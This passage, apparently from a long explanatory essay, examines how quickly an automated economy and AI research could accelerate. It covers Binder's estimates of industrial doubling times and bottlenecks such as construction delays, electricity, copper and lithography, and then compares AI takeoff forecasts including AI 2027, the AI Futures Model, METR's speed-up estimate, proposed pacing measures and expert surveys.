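| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining and replacing fossil fuels | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

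Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Data from 18 rich countries give broadly similar growth rates, so the result isn't specific to the United States.

Robots limit growth less than buildings and machinery do. In the mix of output that grows fastest, construction makes up about 20%, machinery 17%, robot manufacturing 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy would still take about a year to double because most of what it has to copy is buildings, machines and metalworks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times the computing, the economy would double in 2.1 years with plants running as they do now.

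The existing economy has nearly all of this equipment and grows at about 2% a year. People consume roughly four fifths of its output, and much of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them.

These figures assume that robots use the methods of 2017, which suited human workers and low interest rates. In the third part of the series, Binder removes offices and drivers' cabs, substitutes cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and lets robots use labour-intensive methods from as far back as 1947. The doubling time falls to four to eight months. This estimate is less secure than the one-year figure, partly because the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built are Claude's estimates and are not based on measurements.

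### What delay does to compounding

A new factory contributes nothing until it is finished, and at high growth rates that wait is expensive. Binder illustrates this with an economy that has one kind of capital, *K*. It reinvests all its output, but new capital starts work only after a delay of *T* years:

growth of *K* now = *r* × (*K* as it was *T* years ago)

Here *r* is the growth rate the economy would have with no delay. If capital grows steadily at a rate *g*, the capital of *T* years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(*gT*), so

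*g* × e^(*gT*) = *r*

An economy that would double every year if there were no delay has *r* = 0.69, and one that would double every six months has *r* = 1.39. The table gives the equation's solution for both. It illustrates how delay works and is not a forecast.

| Delay before new capital starts work | Doubling time when *r* = 0.69 | Doubling time when *r* = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
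| 6 months | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |

Growth still compounds with a three-year delay, but the doubling time is 2.4 times as long in the slower economy and 3.4 times as long in the faster one. The delay also reduces the benefit of better machines. With that delay, making capital twice as productive shortens the doubling time from 2.4 years to 1.7. Cutting the delay to one year, with no gain in productivity, shortens it slightly more, to 1.6 years.

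The formula describes growth that is already under way, so it overstates early growth. If new factories take three years to build and construction starts on the first day of a takeoff, they add no output for the first three years.

The delays in Binder's main calculation average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Six months corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders commit materials gradually and the last ones are in place only briefly before the building is finished. The more detailed version in the third part leaves out order backlogs. For example, it assumes a large transformer takes three months, which is the time needed to make one, although buyers wait more than two years. This is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for some time, since it would have built enough transformer factories, but much too optimistic for the first few years,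 when the backlog is the problem. The fastest scenario also removes all permitting time but keeps some physical minimums, such as the time concrete needs to harden.

### The slow first doubling

The United States can't grow at the von Neumann rate straight away because it has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. In the second part of the series, Binder models the change from the present mix of industries, using a coarser table of 71 sectors. An imaginary planner chooses where to invest while keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level.

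Machinery and metals would double within months, since they start small and the planner can divert a lot of output to expanding them. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest essential industries to double because they are already large and each extra unit of output needs a lot of capital. If plants ran day and night and new capital worked immediately, utilities would double in 2.4 years. If new capital took half a year to start working and half of all output went to investment, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the next 2.3. With a one-year delay and only 30% of output going to investment, the first would take 6.7 years.

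Scrapping existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and a house contains little that would help build a power station. The planner is also better than any real government or market, because it never misjudges demand or builds the wrong thing. On the other hand, companies would probably have begun shifting towards robots and heavy industry before AI could do every job.

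Electricity supply therefore wouldn't double during a two-year takeoff, even if robots could do all physical work from the first day. This limits AI less than it limits the economy. Data centres use only a small share of the world's electricity, so they could grow severalfold by taking a larger share, if they had enough chips and grid connections.

The result also makes it harder to believe that AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. Doing so within a few years would require a huge increase in electricity, and Binder's planner takes about four years to reach the first doubling, even with robots already available.

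### How fast copying could eventually become

Growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. From experience curves in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar infer that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the robot population would grow eightfold in the first three years, eightfold again in the next year and a half, and eightfold again in the nine months after that. Most of the acceleration would come after the end of a two-year takeoff. The starting assumption is also shaky, because experience curves varied so much between products during the war.

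Davidson and Hadshar use animal reproduction to estimate a limit on how fast robots could double. In ideal conditions, a pair of fruit flies could become about 200 adults in eight days, and a rat population can double in about six weeks. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. A rough check suggests that learning could shorten the doubling time that much before robots ran short of energy. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion if each used as much power as a human body.

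Fruit flies show that something with a brain can copy itself in days, but they eat sugar and yeast that other organisms have already made, while an industry has to start with ore and sand. Algae start with raw materials, and the fastest double in a couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or form large rigid structures. Biology also isn't a strict limit, since engineers have often built things that outperform animals.

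Binder looks for a firmer limit in energy. A power plant can't pay for its own replacement until it has generated the energy that went into building it, which takes a length of time called the energy payback time. An economy that depends on such plants can't grow faster than

1 ÷ energy payback time

If an all-electric economy ran on today's solar farms, the farms would take about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build them, so the economy couldn't double in less than 1.1 years. Binder then designs a solar power system to copy itself as fast as possible. Its panels are plastic films less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which last one year instead of 25. Robots unroll them and staple them to the ground. With iron batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once the factories that make it and the time each step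 takes are counted, it could double in about 16 days.

The design assumes decades of engineering progress. It needs a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Even if the design works, that would establish only that energy need not prevent industry from doubling in weeks. Binder says that robots and chips might limit growth more because their supply chains are longer.

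Nanotechnology might be faster because small machines can move very quickly. If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and takes up to 200 steps a second. But Binder notes that molecular machines would still have to store energy overnight and move it over long distances, which would limit their doubling time to weeks. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. None of these calculations includes the time needed to invent such machines.

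### Metals and oil

Mining is only about 1% of American output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only slightly. Iron and aluminium ores are plentiful. Copper is scarcer, and the average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below a copper content of roughly 0.1%, the energy needed for extraction could jump a hundredfold or more, because the copper is bound up in the minerals of ordinary rock. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which carries the same current in a thicker but lighter wire.

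Opening enough mines quickly may be harder than finding enough ore. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. If new capital used as much copper as existing capital, doubling the world's capital stock in four years would require 200 million tonnes of copper a year, almost nine times what mines produce now. A new copper mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, though much of that time is spent on exploration, financing and permits.

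Oil would run short sooner, because building an economy four times larger with today's methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Burning coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. With solar or nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030, and plants running day and night, Binder finds doubling times of about 1.4 to 1.5 years before construction delays. Shortages of raw materials would therefore change what an industrial explosion used and slow it somewhat, but probably wouldn't prevent it.

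### Tasks, hands and lithography machines

Full automation is a much bigger assumption, but Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would matter little at first. If one task in 20 still needed people, everyone who had done the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers.

This works if the last task is something most people can learn, such as fitting pipes in awkward spaces, but not if it is adjusting the optics of a lithography machine, which very few people know how to do. The calculation also assumes AI has already taken over the other 19 tasks. Jones and Tonetti get slow growth from weak links largely because their model automates tasks gradually, whereas Binder's calculation starts after nearly all of them have been automated. Both could be right if full automation takes decades and rapid growth follows.

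Binder thinks robots already have good enough hands but lack the intelligence to use them well. People with simple hook prostheses farm and weld, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. These examples show that crude hands can do a lot under skilled control, but not that they can do it quickly or survive years of continuous work. If a robot cost $100,000 and did half as much as a person over the same hours, the payback time would rise from six weeks to about nine months, and the robot would have to last longer than that to be worth building.

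The tables also group specialised equipment into broad categories. They count purchases in dollars, so a million dollars' worth of lathes can substitute for a million dollars' worth of any other machine in the same category. But a lathe factory can't make the mirrors for an EUV lithography machine. In comments on the first part of the series, readers suggested that advanced chips, and EUV lithography in particular, might be the main obstacle to yearly doubling. Binder doubted this, because chips are a small part of the capital and an economy can make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. He conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector and that he had not investigated it in detail.

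ASML's plans show how large the gap is. If output of EUV machines grew by 30% a year, it would double in 2.6 years, and the number in use would take longer to double. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who works on chip yields, cites an industry projection that capacity for advanced chips will grow by 14% a year, which would double it in a little over five years. The engineer expects AI to do the office work of a chip factory 100 to 1,000 times faster and to train technicians quickly, but thinks strong physical constraints would remain.

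An industrial explosion might not need many more advanced chips at first. Binder estimates that a server with eight H100 chips could do the thinking for about 130 workers. At that rate, the million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's Abilene campus could direct a robot workforce larger than American manufacturing's. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate implies about ten times as many chips per worker. The true requirement could differ from either estimate by much more than tenfold, because estimates of the brain's computing power span several orders of magnitude. A shortage of lithography machines would slow the growth of AI much sooner than it would stop robots from building factories.

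### From what is possible to what is likely

The von Neumann rate is a maximum, which an economy reaches only if someone chooses to reinvest nearly everything. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder argues that competition would push owners to reinvest. If two countries began at the same size and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. This gives rival states a strong incentive to reinvest, although a country that already felt secure might prefer to spend more of its new wealth.

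Binder replies, fairly, that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that AI won't automate everything, and that we can't tell from the production data whether they are right.

More detailed engineering could at least show how quickly the hardest things could be copied. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It calls growth rates taken from fruit flies weak evidence. It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and estimating how long the technology would take to build. The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Binder's work on energy.

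Such estimates have sometimes proved correct. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, and a rocket got there 41 years later. Epoch AI, which cites this example, admits that it chose cases that had succeeded. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also didn't predict when a rocket would reach space, only that it was possible.

A good next estimate would be for an EUV lithography machine. It would require knowing how long Zeiss takes to polish and measure a mirror, how many mirrors it could work on at once, and how long it takes to make the polishing equipment. Suppose copying the equipment takes a year, making a mirror takes another year, and final assembly takes six months. A million robots could build a hundred production lines in parallel, but the first additional machine would still arrive after two and a half years. If AI found a way to polish a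 mirror in a week, the wait would fall to about a year and a half.

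## Forecasts and scenarios

An engineering estimate covers only how long the work will take. To predict when it will be finished, a forecaster also has to judge when AI will be able to do it and which shortages will matter by then. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Alexander and other colleagues, and they published it through a non-profit, the AI Futures Project. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

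### Software first, factories later

In the story, OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any person by March 2027, one that outperforms its best researchers by August, and superintelligence by December. It is short of chips for experiments all year. In June it runs 250,000 copies of its AI on 6% of its compute and uses 25% for experiments. Its algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would with people alone, but overall progress is only about five times as fast, because half of normal progress comes from adding compute, which still grows at its usual rate. By September 300,000 copies are thinking 50 times as fast as a person, which is roughly equal to the labour of 15 million researchers. Algorithms still improve only 50 times as fast as usual, because the copies don't have enough compute for experiments.

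In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, factories become important in 2028, after superintelligence has arrived. America and China set up special economic zones where they waive most rules, and the AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The scenario models this buildup on the conversion of car plants during the Second World War. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. The robot economy by itself would double in about a year. New drugs still move through the FDA at an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

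Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, separates two kinds of bottleneck in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Limited compute could slow AI progress, while construction times and regulation could slow the automation of everything else. In the *AI 2027* scenario, limited compute slows AI progress without stopping it, and construction times and regulation take effect too late to prevent a fast takeoff.

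The forecast for the robot build-out looks optimistic even with superintelligent managers. The wartime Willow Run plant took three years to reach full pace, and robot makers are starting from a very small base. Kokotajlo has since suggested, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, that converted car factories could create a robot economy within months. The wartime record is much better evidence that a converted factory could make its first product within a year than that it could reach mass production in that time.

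### How the dates were calculated

For each step in the software part of *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long human researchers would need with a fixed stock of chips, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Time with human researchers only | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years (15% chance of no time at all) | 5 to 25 times |
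| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

The median forecast compresses about 118 years of human research into about one year. The 80% range runs from three months to more than 70 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they relied heavily on intuition.

They did allow for waiting by assuming that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, since researchers would still have to run experiments and discuss the results. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold gain would require coding to have taken about 80% of research time. This seems high, although faster coding would also give teams more freedom to choose which projects to run.

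### Experiments in the later model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced this method with a fuller simulation, though many of its inputs are still guesses. It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Faster coding gets experiments ready sooner, but soon more are ready than the chips can run, and further gains in coding speed add little. Better taste continues to help because each experiment yields more useful information. In the terms of the dispute over Kelly's essay, chips limit *P*, the number of experiments a laboratory can run at once, while taste reduces *N*, the number it needs.

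Software progress accelerates even without more chips if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, progress fades until the developer gets more compute. The simulations produce both outcomes.

The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Including them would make takeoffs faster, since they could only add to the supply of compute. Partly for this reason, Eli Lifland raised the model's 43% chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within three years to 60% in his own forecast. He raised the chance of doing so within one year only from 26% to 30%. The smaller one-year adjustment fits the lead times for chips, because new hardware can contribute much more in three years than in one.

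At first the model also assumed that better algorithms take effect immediately. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time needed to train a new AI model with those algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that the model still left out other sequential steps, so he gave a 25% chance that such steps would prevent AI from advancing from automated coding to expert level in less than six months.

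### Revisions and events

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's help with research. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

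METR's report on Anthropic then caused a larger change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

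The crucial number is how much AI itself has sped up progress. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the increase to AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But if Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the increase, the speed-up falls below 1.45.

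The group also tried simpler extrapolations, which predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' own reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which is surprising because progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August they put it at 70 to 90%, with AI's contribution to research well behind the other measures. Either that contribution jumped within a few months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

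Some of the scenario's other predictions did well. It predicted that coding automation would take off in early 2026 and that Chinese models would be about six months behind the American leader. One index showed a gap of about four months. But it also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The robot build-out starts in 2028 in the scenario, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

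### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. A day later, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher.

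The estimate is so low because the delay holds up only one training run. Anthropic can keep running experiments on its existing models, and the postponed run can use any resulting improvements. The company loses the new model's help for six weeks, but its existing models are nearly as useful. Losing two and a half days out of 42 is like doing research about 6% more slowly during the delay.

Lifland and his colleagues have used the same kind of modelling for other ways of slowing down, some of which would have much larger effects:

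| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model can help with AI research | 2 weeks to a superhuman researcher, 4 weeks to automating nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait before each new model can help | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

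The waiting periods have more effect because they apply to every new AI model throughout the takeoff. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model through to superintelligence and found that a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

The limit on compute comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut the compute for that research by more than three quarters.

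Physical delays should work in a similar way. In this model, a late electrical transformer that held up one training cluster for six weeks would barely change the date of superintelligence, but a chip shortage that removed three quarters of the experiments would change it a great deal. The model assumes that research depends heavily on experiments, so this result isn't independent evidence that they are the bottleneck.

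The group doesn't seem to expect physical shortages to delay superintelligence long enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group had proposed deliberately delaying it until 2040.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public.

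It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' middle range ran from 2039 to 2065.

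Because of that assumption, someone who held both median views would give the system only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and wouldn't reach even odds until the late 2050s. The definition also leaves out physical work, so the dates are little help in estimating when robots could build factories.

### Why the forecasts differ

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, which is close to the panel's milestone, could well arrive before 2028. Its forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, whereas the panellists had to allow for laws, wars, recessions, the time it takes to turn a laboratory model into an affordable product, and the time their colleagues would need to agree that it met the milestone. The panellists also answered several months before METR's report.

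Forecasters probably disagree mainly about the route to superintelligence. If the software loop works, a few companies can get there with roughly the chips they have, and slow adoption and manufacturing hardly matter. Forecasters who doubt this think progress will have to wait for more chips, data or experience from use. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* takes a middle position, in which AI companies first race to deploy their products, AI's share of the economy grows for several years, and the takeoff comes only in 2032. Its speed then depends on what kind of algorithm researchers find.

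Economists tend to expect a further delay between capable AI and economic growth. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast growth under rapid AI progress, the typical forecast was still only a few per cent a year. This forecast and the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model are both compatible with superintelligence arriving early.

### What surveys can settle

A survey can show what informed people believe, but their answers depend heavily on the question. According to the AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of either 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics objected to how it had interpreted a question about what the panel would later conclude. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first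 of the panel's reports, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A median doesn't show that disagreement, or whether the experts who expect a chip shortage to slow AI are right.

Recent forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Naam (2026) thinks the software loop is far too weak to cause runaway progress, but he concedes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

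Forecasts of construction, by contrast, have recently been too optimistic. Of the five data centres that Epoch AI expected to pass a gigawatt in the first seven months of 2026, at least four were probably late. If forecasters keep underestimating software progress and overestimating the speed of construction, software will get further ahead of hardware than they expect, and a takeoff will depend even more on what AI can do with the chips it already has.
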